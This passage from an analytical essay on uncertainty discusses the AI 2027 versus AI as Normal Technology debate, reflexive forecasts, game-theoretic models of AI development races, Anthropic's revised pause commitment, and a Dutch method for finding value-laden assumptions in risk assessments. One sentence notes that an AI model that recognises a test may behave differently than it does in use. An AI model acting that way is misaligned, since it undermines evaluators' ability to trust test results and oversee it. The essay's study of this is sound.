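total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where each s is a score and each w a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Here is an invented example with two salmon feeds, scored from 0 to 100:

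| | Soya | Fish trimmings |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer: cost (weight 0.7) | 80–90 | 40–60 |
| Farmer: fish health (0.3) | 50–70 | 70–80 |
| **Farmer's total** | **71–84** | **49–66** |
| Campaigner: land use (0.6) | 20–40 | 80–90 |
| Campaigner: fish health (0.4) | 50–70 | 70–80 |
| **Campaigner's total** | **32–52** | **76–86** |

The farmer prefers soya at its worst to trimmings at their best, and the campaigner prefers trimmings just as firmly. They gave identical scores for fish health, so further trials on the fish would probably not resolve their disagreement, which comes from the criteria each left out. If they had used the same criteria with different weights, the disagreement would be better described as conflicting preferences. Wide, overlapping ranges would have suggested missing knowledge.

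The method is less clear about why someone left a criterion out. The farmer may never have thought about land use, or may have thought about it and given it no weight, so the interviewer has to ask.

### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two essays from April 2025 offer a good test of the concept. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. It predicts that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. Twelve days later, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as normal technologies even though both transformed society, and they reject treating AI as something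 like a separate species.

Both sides say they disagree about more than dates. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, calls the biggest difference "paradigmatic". In their newsletter, also named AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe two worldviews, each with its own assumptions, vocabulary and ways of interpreting evidence.

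Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that there was no reason for evolution to make human brains as good as possible at forecasting. But Narayanan and Kapoor count people's tools, including AI, as part of human ability. So Alexander was comparing AI with an unaided brain, while Narayanan and Kapoor were comparing it with a team of experts with computers.

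The frames also lead to different remedies, as they do in the Guadiana. Narayanan and Kapoor think that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so there are many points at which to intervene after a company has developed it. They recommend defences spread across society (resilience) over extraordinary restrictions on AI companies (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026, *AI as Normal Technology*). The AI Futures Project concentrates on development. It proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

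Narayanan and Kapoor probably overstate the problem when they warn that anyone who mixes the two worldviews may end up with an inconsistent hodgepodge. In the same article they say that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so that a reader could coherently accept one and not the other. The journalist Derek Thompson did this, by their account. He agreed that AI would change the labour market slowly but thought its dangers might justify extraordinary government action. Their framing is therefore partly a bundle of separate claims, which people can examine one at a time.

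The two teams did some of this themselves in November 2025, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They defined strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. They agreed that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it would stop being one if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade. Three members of the *AI 2027* team gave median arrival dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect strong AGI any time soon, and thought that people would outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

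Much of the dispute therefore consists of forecasts, although frames affect how each side would read the results:

| Question | Kind of difference | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI outperform the best human teams at AI research? | Forecast | Events inside AI companies |
| Will that soon produce AI that beats experts at nearly everything? | Forecast, from rival causal models | Events, but probably only after the first has happened |
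| How fast is AI spreading? | Data and definition | Agreeing what to count, then measuring it |
| Does human ability include people's tools? | Frame | Saying which contest one means |
| Should policy concentrate on development or deployment? | Frame, partly dependent on the forecasts | Discussion, and the answers to the first two questions |

The third question shows how a frame can affect how people read even present data, since each side can cite different figures that are both true. People who think AI is spreading at record speed cite the 100 million users ChatGPT gained in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in AI as Normal Technology that access is not the same as use. Almost a year after ChatGPT got its "thinking" models, under 1% of users used them on any given day.

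On the first question, the *AI 2027* team has behaved like ordinary forecasters. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In November 2026 the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of their scenario. They now forecast that AI will become superhuman at AI research during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows it down.

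That evidence bears less on the second question. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR measured AI's contribution to AI research, while people who expect slower change usually dispute the next step, because they think AI will still need data from other fields that it can't get by improving its own design. This seems right, and it means the same forecast could come true without either camp having to change its view.

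They nevertheless agree more than they did about what would count as a refutation. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said that their framework applied even to AI that improves itself, though they admitted in a footnote that such AI would make them more likely to be wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan includes this caveat in the main claim, saying that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI.

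A purely numerical disagreement is easier to handle. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%. Ege Erdil, the other guest on Patel's podcast, puts it at around 20%. Both are estimating the probability of the same event, so by 2029 they should know whether it happened.

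Suppose that a company automates all its AI research in 2027 and employment hardly changes over the following year. Narayanan and the *AI 2027* team might still disagree about what this showed. Narayanan has argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, so he could say that the result confirmed his view. The *AI 2027* team could call it the last stage before superintelligence. In *Asterisk*, the two teams said that they were working on metrics to tell their predicted futures apart. Those metrics would be most useful if each team wrote down beforehand how it would interpret a result like this one.

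## Uncertainty from people's choices and reactions

People can agree about how to frame a problem and about all the facts, yet be unable to predict what will happen because it depends on choices that nobody has made. Walker and colleagues count human behaviour and the dynamics of societies as variability, alongside randomness in nature. That category combines at least three different things, all of which the town planning its dike might encounter:

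- **Behaviour that people can sample** varies from person to person but follows a stable pattern. Some households leave when they get a flood warning and others stay. Records of past floods would give the council a fair estimate of the share that leaves.
- **Strategic uncertainty** arises when each actor's best choice depends on what the others choose. If a town on the opposite bank raises its dike, the flood will spill over on this side. Each town therefore wants to know the other's plans before it decides.
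- **Reflexive uncertainty** arises when people react to the assessment itself. If the council publishes a map showing little risk behind the new dike, people may build houses there, and a flood would then do more damage.

Only the first resembles the weights of newborn babies, which do not depend on each other or on anyone's forecast.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Climate projections can affect future warming, because governments set policy partly in response to them and emissions depend partly on policy. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, concluded that reflexive behaviour, meaning actions explicitly influenced by information, is "largely intractable" for prediction. Anyone who gives each emissions scenario a probability would also have to predict how people will respond to it.

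Take an invented drought. Without any warning, a city's reservoir has a 90% chance of running dry by September. When the water company publishes a forecast p, households save water in proportion to it, and the chance becomes

f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p.

If the company publishes 90%, the true chance falls to 18%. The water will probably last, and people may say the company was wrong, even though the water lasted because of its warning. If the company publishes 18% instead, households relax and the chance rises to about 76%. Only a forecast of 50% remains correct after publication, because f(0.5) = 0.5.

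The company can find that number only if it knows how households respond, and sometimes no such number exists. Suppose the risk is 90% if households do nothing, and they ignore any forecast below 60%. A forecast of 60% or more makes them save enough to cut the risk to 10%. No published forecast can then be right, because any forecast below 60% is too low and any other is too high.

"Largely intractable" is probably too strong for droughts, because a water company can learn from earlier ones how people respond. It fits a century of climate policy better, because that happens only once.

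The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued for assigning probabilities anyway. When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published emissions scenarios without probabilities in 2000, he objected that users would make their own guesses, which would be worse than the experts'. His argument is a good one when a decision can't wait. A council that builds a dike is in effect betting on some scenarios over others, even if nobody has assigned them probabilities.

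Dessai and Hulme thought it was still unsettled whether probabilities help with adaptation, and that the answer depends heavily on the context. They saw promise in combining scenarios with conditional probabilities. The hydrologist could say, for instance, that the river has a 0.1% chance of overtopping the dike in 2050 if emissions are low and a 0.4% chance if they are high. She wouldn't need to predict climate policy to give either figure. The water company could likewise say that the risk is 90% if nobody saves water and 10% if everyone does, which remains true however people react.

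A conditional forecast leaves the council to decide how seriously to take each condition, but the council may not need probabilities to do so. If a dike designed for high emissions costs only slightly more, the council can build it without estimating how likely high emissions are. Smith and Stern (2011) similarly argue that governments can act rationally on climate change even when climate science can't supply probabilities.

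AI models can also react to being assessed. When a model recognises a test, the result is a less reliable guide to how it will behave in use.

### A race with two possible outcomes

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, compete for a market worth 10. Each decides once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, they share the market safely. A developer that races alone takes all of it, and if both race they share it. But any racing, by one or both, brings a probability d of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If d is 60%, the expected payoffs (A's first) are:

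| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. This game has two equilibria. If both developers hold back, one that switched to racing would get 4 instead of 5. If both race, one that switched to holding back would get 0 instead of 2.

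A's best choice depends on the probability q that B will hold back. Holding back is worth 5q to A, and racing is worth 4q + 2(1 − q), so A should hold back only if q is above two thirds. B faces the same calculation about A. Even if both developers and an outside analyst knew every number in the table for certain, they could not work out which outcome to expect from those numbers alone.

In this example, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the risk d falls below 50%. If d is 30%, racing alone is worth 7 and racing together 3.5. Each developer then does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer the 5 they would get if both held back. This game involves little strategic uncertainty, because an analyst who knows the payoffs can predict that both will race.

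How much developers mind a disaster can also affect whether they race. The table treats a disaster as no worse than losing the market. If both developers instead valued a disaster at −10, each would get only 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 from racing alone at a risk of 30%, and holding back together would again be an equilibrium. Two analysts who predict different outcomes may therefore disagree about the size of the risk, about how much developers mind a disaster, or only about what each developer expects of the other.

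### Why neither nature fits

A's uncertainty about what B will do is epistemic if B has already decided in secret, because A could discover that decision. But B may be waiting to see what A will do while A waits for B, and then there is no decision for either to discover. More research on the payoffs won't help, because both sides already know them.

Variability doesn't fit much better. A race to build a powerful technology may happen only once, so nobody can calculate a frequency from earlier races between the same developers. Publishing such a frequency would also affect what the developers do. A credible report that B races 80% of the time would give A a reason to race, which would give B a reason to race too. The strategic uncertainty here is also reflexive, because the forecast helps bring about the race it predicts.

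A reasonable objection to this argument is that experiments can sample how people behave in such situations. In Fernández Domingos and Han's (2026) *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved her one and a half steps and paid more, but added to her private risk of a setback if she won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

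People in the experiment took unsafe options about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In the fullest regressions, which covered 338 people, the odds of an unsafe move were roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival's last move had been unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses after neither of their planned hypotheses held up, so the patterns need confirming. The risk in the experiment fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

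Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't remove the strategic uncertainty. Two players who copy each other's last move respond predictably, but the outcome depends on their first moves. They will stay safe if both start safe and stay unsafe if both start unsafe.

The closest existing label is Wynne's "indeterminacy", which refers to outcomes that are open because nobody has fixed the conditions they depend on. "Strategic" is more informative because it suggests a remedy. The two developers could sign an agreement and let inspectors verify compliance, which would settle the outcome without anyone learning more about the technology.

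### Models of a race between developers

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early formal model of an AI race. Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

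Suppose there are two teams and both know that the leader is ahead by Δ. To win, the follower must cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety, and winning in this way is worth about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

s ≤ Δ / e.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity is only 0.2, the leader can be completely safe. More surprisingly, knowing more about a rival's progress can make disaster more likely, because a leader who learns that her rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also highlights this result.

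The teams in that model make one decision and cannot respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. When the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good.

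In the simplest case this risk is a constant λ per year. Two equally advanced firms then do at least as well by keeping pace with safety as by racing if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β),

where α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If profits would grow by 10% a year when both race, and safety advances at half of full speed, racing gains each firm an extra 5% a year. A disaster risk above 5% a year outweighs that.

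Firms that prefer a shared pace won't necessarily reach one. Fudenberg and Koh found that only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, that both racing and pacing are equilibria when it is intermediate, and that pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not when it is high. In the one-shot game above, by contrast, mutual racing is always an equilibrium unless disaster is certain. If firms can respond to each other, one that pauses can expect its rival to slow down too, because the rival also wants to avoid a disaster.

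Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information. If firms can hide their progress for a while, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival notices. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a team with more information is more tempted to cut corners, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, information also helps a firm catch a rival that cheats. So people who disagree about whether AI companies should reveal their progress to each other may have different models in mind, in which case more data on the companies' current capabilities wouldn't settle the disagreement.

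Writers also disagree about which game real developers are playing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation where everyone may be safer if all slow down, but any company that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits the game with two equilibria equally well. A developer certain that its rivals had stopped would still race in a prisoner's dilemma but would hold back in the other game.

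*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues formally that AI racing is a prisoner's dilemma, using a formula in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its opponent's. Racing is always the better choice in this model because the formula leaves out the harm from a disaster. The conclusion is therefore as much a judgement about what governments care about as a finding about AI.

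### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

Anthropic changed a commitment in 2026 partly because of its rivals. In the first version of its safety policy, published in 2023, it had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

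The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

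Anthropic now promises to delay development as needed in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that it is well ahead. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models can make such an argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

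Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the temptation to race is greatest. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it may consider pausing in other cases too, but it did not promise to. The promises also depend on information about rivals that Anthropic expects it will often lack. And if every developer adopted the second promise, they could all keep it whether all of them were careful or none were.

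Whether Anthropic was right to drop the unconditional promise depends partly on which game it is in. If A credibly promises to hold back whatever happens and the risk of disaster is 60%, B does better by holding back too, so the promise secures the good outcome. If the risk is 30%, B races and A gets nothing. Anthropic assumes something like the second case in its argument.

There is some evidence that rivals do follow. In announcing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the 2023 version. But publishing a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing. The legal-affairs publication Lawfare notes that no company paused after an open letter in 2023 asked all of them to stop large training runs for six months. Its explanation is that none could be confident the others would follow. That is plausible, but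 companies that did not want to pause would have behaved the same way.

Rivalry was only one of Anthropic's reasons. It also found that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. For instance, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Better tests could reduce this epistemic uncertainty, but they would not show whether Anthropic's rivals would stop. Anthropic also cited slow government action and security requirements that it might be unable to meet alone.

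Company leaders have since said they would like to slow down together. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. By September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had also called for slower development, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Such statements are weak evidence of what a developer will do. In the table above, A gains if B holds back, whether A holds back (5 instead of 0) or races (4 instead of 2). A developer that planned to race would therefore have the same reason to call for restraint as one that planned to hold back.

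Actions that rivals can check are better evidence. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Such access could reduce uncertainty about those two companies, but not about developers elsewhere. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Amodei said in December he would support a pause only if it was verifiable and included China. Anthropic had warned in June that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

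## Finding the value-laden assumptions in an assessment

An analyst has to make assumptions when she can't predict what people will do, or when she lacks data or time. An assumption is value-laden if evidence doesn't settle it, so interests, values or practical limits may have influenced her choice. Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen (2005), in *A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments*, proposed a way to find such assumptions in environmental assessments. They observed that public arguments tend to focus on assumptions that look political, although a technical assumption can change the result just as much.

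They use the word "value" broadly, for four kinds of influence on an analyst's choice:

- **Socio-political:** her political preferences or interests.
- **Disciplinary:** the field she trained in.
- **Epistemic:** the approach she prefers.
- **Practical:** a deadline, a budget or a lack of data.

*A method for the analysis of assumptions in model-based environmental assessments* (Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen, 2011) groups practical influences with socio-political ones as "non-epistemic" values. An assumption may therefore count as "value-laden" because someone made it in a hurry to meet a deadline, although most people would not call a deadline a value.

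The method measures only potential value-ladenness, meaning how much room there was for values to affect the choice. Kloprogge and colleagues think nobody can measure their actual influence, because many factors affect a choice and the analyst is unaware of some of them.

### The seven steps

The method applies to a calculation chain, the series of models and calculations that leads to a result. Many of the assumptions arise at the joints of the chain because, as PBL explains, the output of one model often doesn't fit the input that the next one requires. The steps are:

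1. **List the assumptions**, including the implicit ones. Analysts reconstruct the chain from documents and interviews, and other experts check the list.
2. **Choose the key assumptions.** Ideally, analysts recalculate the result under different assumptions. That may require a new model, so participants usually estimate the influence instead. Each ranks, say, seven assumptions. The first gets seven points, the second six and so on, and the group adds up the points.
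3. **Score the key assumptions** on the criteria below. The group discusses each criterion, and then everyone scores alone.
4. **Find the weak links**, which combine low scores with a large influence on the result. A diagnostic diagram like the one in NUSAP shows them.
5. **Examine the separate scores** to see which kind of value may be involved, where the participants disagree, and whether a different assumption is feasible.
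6. **Revise the assessment** by replacing an assumption or by calculating the result under several.
7. **Report** the key assumptions, the alternatives, the reasons for each choice and how far the result depends on them. Kloprogge and colleagues compare this to the leaflet that comes with a medicine.

Analysts who use the method during the assessment can still revise the calculation. The aim isn't to raise the scores or make everyone agree.

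The scoring matrix adapts the pedigree idea from data to assumptions. It has seven criteria, and a score of 1 lies between the two descriptions:

| Criterion | Score 2 | Score 0 | How it is meant to detect values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical limits | They hardly affected the choice | Without them the analyst would have assumed something totally different | A deadline, budget or lack of data may have forced the choice |
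| Plausibility | Plausible | Fictive or speculative | With little evidence, more depends on the analyst's preferences |
| Room for other choices | Hardly any alternatives | Ample alternatives | She could pick the one that suited her approach |
| Agreement among peers | Many would assume the same | Few would | Colleagues with other training or methods would choose differently |
| Agreement among stakeholders | Many would assume the same | Few would | People with other political views or interests would choose differently |
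| Analyst's views and interests | The choice is hardly sensitive to them | The choice is sensitive to them | Asks directly about social and political influence |
| Influence on the result | Only local | Largely determines the final result | Does not detect values, but shows whether they would matter |

The pedigree score is the average of the first six scores. A low score for peer agreement doesn't necessarily mean that a field is divided, since the peers may all agree with each other and only the analyst may have chosen differently. In two trials, participants found stakeholder agreement hard to judge. Some didn't know what to answer, and others said that it depended on which stakeholders they had in mind.

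### Childhood leukaemia near power lines

In 2000 the Health Council of the Netherlands found a fairly consistent association between childhood leukaemia and living near overhead power lines. Researchers at RIVM, the national institute for public health and the environment, then calculated that if the lines' magnetic fields were responsible, they would cause 0.4 to 0.5 of the country's about 110 cases a year. Since 2005 the government has advised local authorities to avoid, where reasonable, creating new situations in which children spend long periods in fields that average above 0.4 microtesla over a year.

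The calculation was the subject of a study by de Jong, Wardekker and van der Sluijs (2010), in *Onzekerheden en aannames in kwantitatieve analyse gezondheidsrisico van hoogspanningslijnen*. In simplified form, the calculation is

extra cases = N₁ × I × (RR₁ − 1) + N₂ × I × (RR₂ − 1) + …,

where each N is the number of children in a zone around the lines, I is the normal yearly rate of leukaemia, and each RR is the relative risk, the rate in that zone divided by the normal rate. RIVM estimated the number of children by counting the homes in each zone and assuming 0.49 children per home. With invented figures of 12,000 children in a single zone, a normal rate of 4 in 100,000 and a doubled risk, the formula gives 12,000 × 0.00004 × (2 − 1) = 0.48 extra cases. If the fields do not cause leukaemia, every relative risk due to them is 1 and the answer is zero.

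De Jong and colleagues drew up a list of assumptions from documents and interviews, and six specialists revised it at a workshop. Three of the six worked for KEMA, an electricity testing and consulting company, and the others came from RIVM, the Health Council and Utrecht University. At least two had helped to produce the estimate, so they were partly judging their own work. Of the 35 assumptions on the list, seven belonged to the calculation and 28 came before it, mostly in the medical studies or in applying them to the Netherlands.

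Each participant ranked the nine most influential assumptions. After the group had merged some and dropped others, eight remained. There was time to discuss only five of them, and four participants scored the other three at home. This version of the method used a scale from 0 to 4 and took medians instead of averages. A low score means more room for values or, in the last column, more influence on the result:

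| Assumption | Limits | Plausibility | Choice | Peers | Stakeholders | Interests | Overall | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fields cause leukaemia | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Power lines are the main source of differences in exposure | 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Long-term average exposure causes the effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| There is a threshold | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
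| Current in the year before diagnosis was typical | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Field strength and time spent there set the dose | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The zones have the right width | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| No other factor distorts the association | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

Three assumptions had a very large influence and were highly value-laden: that long-term average exposure causes the effect, that there is a threshold, and that field strength and time determine the dose. The first two have the same overall score, but probably for different reasons.

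The studies had recorded little more than whether children lived near a power line, so analysts could use only the average field in their calculations. Nobody knew whether short peaks, rapid changes or exposure at night mattered more. All six participants said that practical limits had completely determined this choice and that the analyst's interests had little influence on it.

Lack of data also affected the threshold assumption. Few children in the studies had high exposures, so the results fitted either a threshold or a steadily rising risk. But the participants thought that interests mattered here too, and de Jong and colleagues suggest that analysts assumed a threshold to make policy easier. Better exposure records could help with the first assumption. For the second, analysts could calculate the result with and without a threshold and show officials the difference.

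The overall scores are less informative. The causal assumption ranked first for influence, and all six participants gave it 0 for both peer agreement and interests. Its value-ladenness was still rated only medium, because the median ignores how low the lowest scores are. If de Jong and colleagues had used averages, the causal assumption would have scored 1.2, close to the 1.0 of the average-exposure and threshold assumptions.

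Some participants may also have misunderstood what they were scoring. Of the three who answered the question about interests for the width of the zones, two called the choice very sensitive to interests. Yet someone commented under the same criterion that different analysts would reach the same result if the field is taken as the cause. Perhaps the two were scoring how much was at stake. Participants filled in these cards at home, so no discussion could clear up any confusion.

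The assumption about the main source of exposure was ambiguous. Several participants took it to mean only that children near power lines receive more exposure in total than children further away. The literal reading is doubtful, because British and German research cited by De Jong and colleagues found that external sources such as power lines accounted for only 25% to 30% of the homes with fields above 0.4 microtesla. Scores for the assumption's influence ranged from 0 to 4, and the wording may explain some of that spread.

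According to the abstract of the study's 2012 journal version, reprinted in De Ridder's *Overview of the epidemiologic studies on the health effects*, it was premature to put a number on the risk, and the government's precautionary policy was adequate. The first conclusion is a good reason not to quote the figure of half a case a year without its conditions. But the conditional figure is useful, since it suggests that the national toll would be small even if the fields are harmful. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the scores, because whether to keep new homes away from power lines to prevent perhaps one case every two years depends on the cost and on how much protection people want.

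According to the Health Council of the Netherlands' *Power lines and health part I* (2018), the evidence did not prove that magnetic fields cause childhood leukaemia, but there were indications that they do. The Council advised continuing the policy and considering whether to extend it to underground cables. The Council's *Additional argument in support of precautionary policy for overhead power lines* (2022) then reported indications that leukaemia is also more common among adults who live near the lines. None of the 35 assumptions concerned the decision to count only children, which was made before the calculation that the participants examined.

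### Whether a low score reveals a value

The method relies on an inference that runs roughly as follows:

1. The evidence leaves more than one assumption open.
2. Informed people would choose differently among them.
3. The choice changes the result.
4. Therefore values may have decided the choice.

Philosophers of science call a similar line of reasoning the gap argument, because background assumptions have to fill the gap between evidence and conclusion. Stamenkovic, who analyses its structure, complains that people often present it imprecisely. Two assumptions from the first trial of the method show why precision matters here. In that trial, five participants examined a Dutch forecast of deaths and hospital admissions caused by ozone. They identified 24 assumptions and scored 14 of them from 0 to 2. The average scores for the two were:

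| Assumption | Limits | Plausibility | Choice | Peers | Stakeholders | Interests | Average | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The global background level of ozone stays constant | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Harm rises in proportion to the dose | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The assumption of a constant background level fits the first premise poorly. All five participants called it fictive or speculative, which suggests that the evidence counted against it rather than leaving the question open. Modellers often keep an assumption they know to be false because it simplifies the work, and sometimes they overlook a better one. The participants saw almost no influence from the analyst's interests on this assumption, yet it was still among the four weak links.

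The proportional dose assumption shows a problem with the second premise. All five participants thought that many peers would have assumed the same, but they also saw ample alternatives and judged the choice sensitive to the analyst's views and interests. If a whole profession shares a value, nobody in it will choose differently. Peer agreement raised the assumption's average score, which helped keep it off the list of weak links. The score for sensitivity to views and interests would have been a better guide to political influence than the average.

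Informed people may disagree because they have seen different data, so their disagreement does not prove that values are involved. The participants were also only guessing what others would choose. Comparing the choices that separate teams actually made would be better. *Health-Economics Analyses Applied to ELF Electric and Magnetic Fields* (2016) provides material for this by comparing the inputs and assumptions of four analyses of precautions against these fields, from California, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Israel.

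Analysts can often test the third premise by calculation. In the power-line formula, assuming 0.45 children per home instead of 0.49 lowers the answer by 8%, while assuming a relative risk of 1.5 instead of 2 halves it. Participants who only estimate the influence may confuse it with political importance. Five of the six rated the threshold's influence as the strongest possible, although according to one workshop comment, a steadily rising risk would give similar relative risks. Some were thinking of how much the threshold mattered for policy.

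If all three premises hold, the conclusion is almost trivial on the broad definition of values, because anything other than evidence that determined the choice would count as a value, even a favourite method or a tight deadline. Most people have in mind a narrower definition, which covers interests and moral or political views. On that definition the inference can easily fail, because habit, convenience or chance may have determined the choice instead.

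Kloprogge and colleagues also examined a forecast of the length of the growing season. The assessors took it from existing model results without any new calculations, and the model calculated the growing season mainly to estimate how much food people could grow. The participants considered the assumption that this forecast was relevant to report to be a weak link. The assessors probably included it partly, and perhaps largely, because the numbers were already available.

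Further checks could separate these explanations. If a deadline forced a choice, the analyst should be willing to change it when she gets more time. If the choice reflects interests, analysts with opposing interests should choose differently even with the same data and time. Many separate choices that all favour the same side are also suspicious.

There may be a good reason even for assumptions that consistently lean one way. The power-line calculation assumed electrical loads well above those in practice, which may have made the zones too wide, and the ozone forecast used the weather of an unusually bad year. Someone who would rather raise a false alarm than miss a real harm has reason to make both choices. Philosophers discuss this separately as the argument from inductive risk, in which how much evidence people should demand depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Such caution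 is a value, but an analyst can state it openly and a critic can ask for the same calculation without it.

### Sensitivity auditing

Andrea Saltelli, a specialist in sensitivity analysis, later developed a related approach called sensitivity auditing with colleagues including van der Sluijs and Funtowicz. Ordinary sensitivity analysis measures how much a result changes when the inputs change. Sensitivity auditing adds questions about why people built the model and how they use it. Under its seven rules, an auditor checks whether people are using the model mainly to impress, and looks for hidden assumptions and for uncertainty that someone has understated or exaggerated to suit a conclusion. The rules also require modellers to find the sensitive assumptions before their critics do, make the model transparent, check that it addresses the right question as well as calculating correctly, and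 vary the uncertain inputs together.

An outsider can apply these rules to a finished model without organising a workshop. The rules also cover more than the scoring matrix does, because an auditor who asks whether a study did the right sums might well have asked why the power-line study counted only children. But they do not rank the assumptions, so an analyst who has one afternoon to review 35 of them gets less help in deciding where to start. Motives also remain hard to infer. An auditor can show that a range is too narrow by recalculating it, but she needs other evidence to show that somebody narrowed it on purpose.

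## How the Dutch environmental assessment agency used the typologies

Pedigree workshops and matrices take time, so analysts with a deadline will probably skip them unless their employer insists. The Dutch environmental assessment agency did insist, having turned to the typologies after a public scandal. In 1999 the agency was a branch of the public health institute RIVM. It later took the name MNP, left RIVM in 2006 and has been called PBL since 2008.

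### The de Kwaadsteniet affair

On 20 January 1999 the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* ran the front-page headline "Environmental Institute Lies and Deceives". It had interviewed Hans de Kwaadsteniet, a senior statistician at RIVM, and printed an article by him. He had spent years trying to convince his superiors that the institute relied too much on computer models and too little on measurement.

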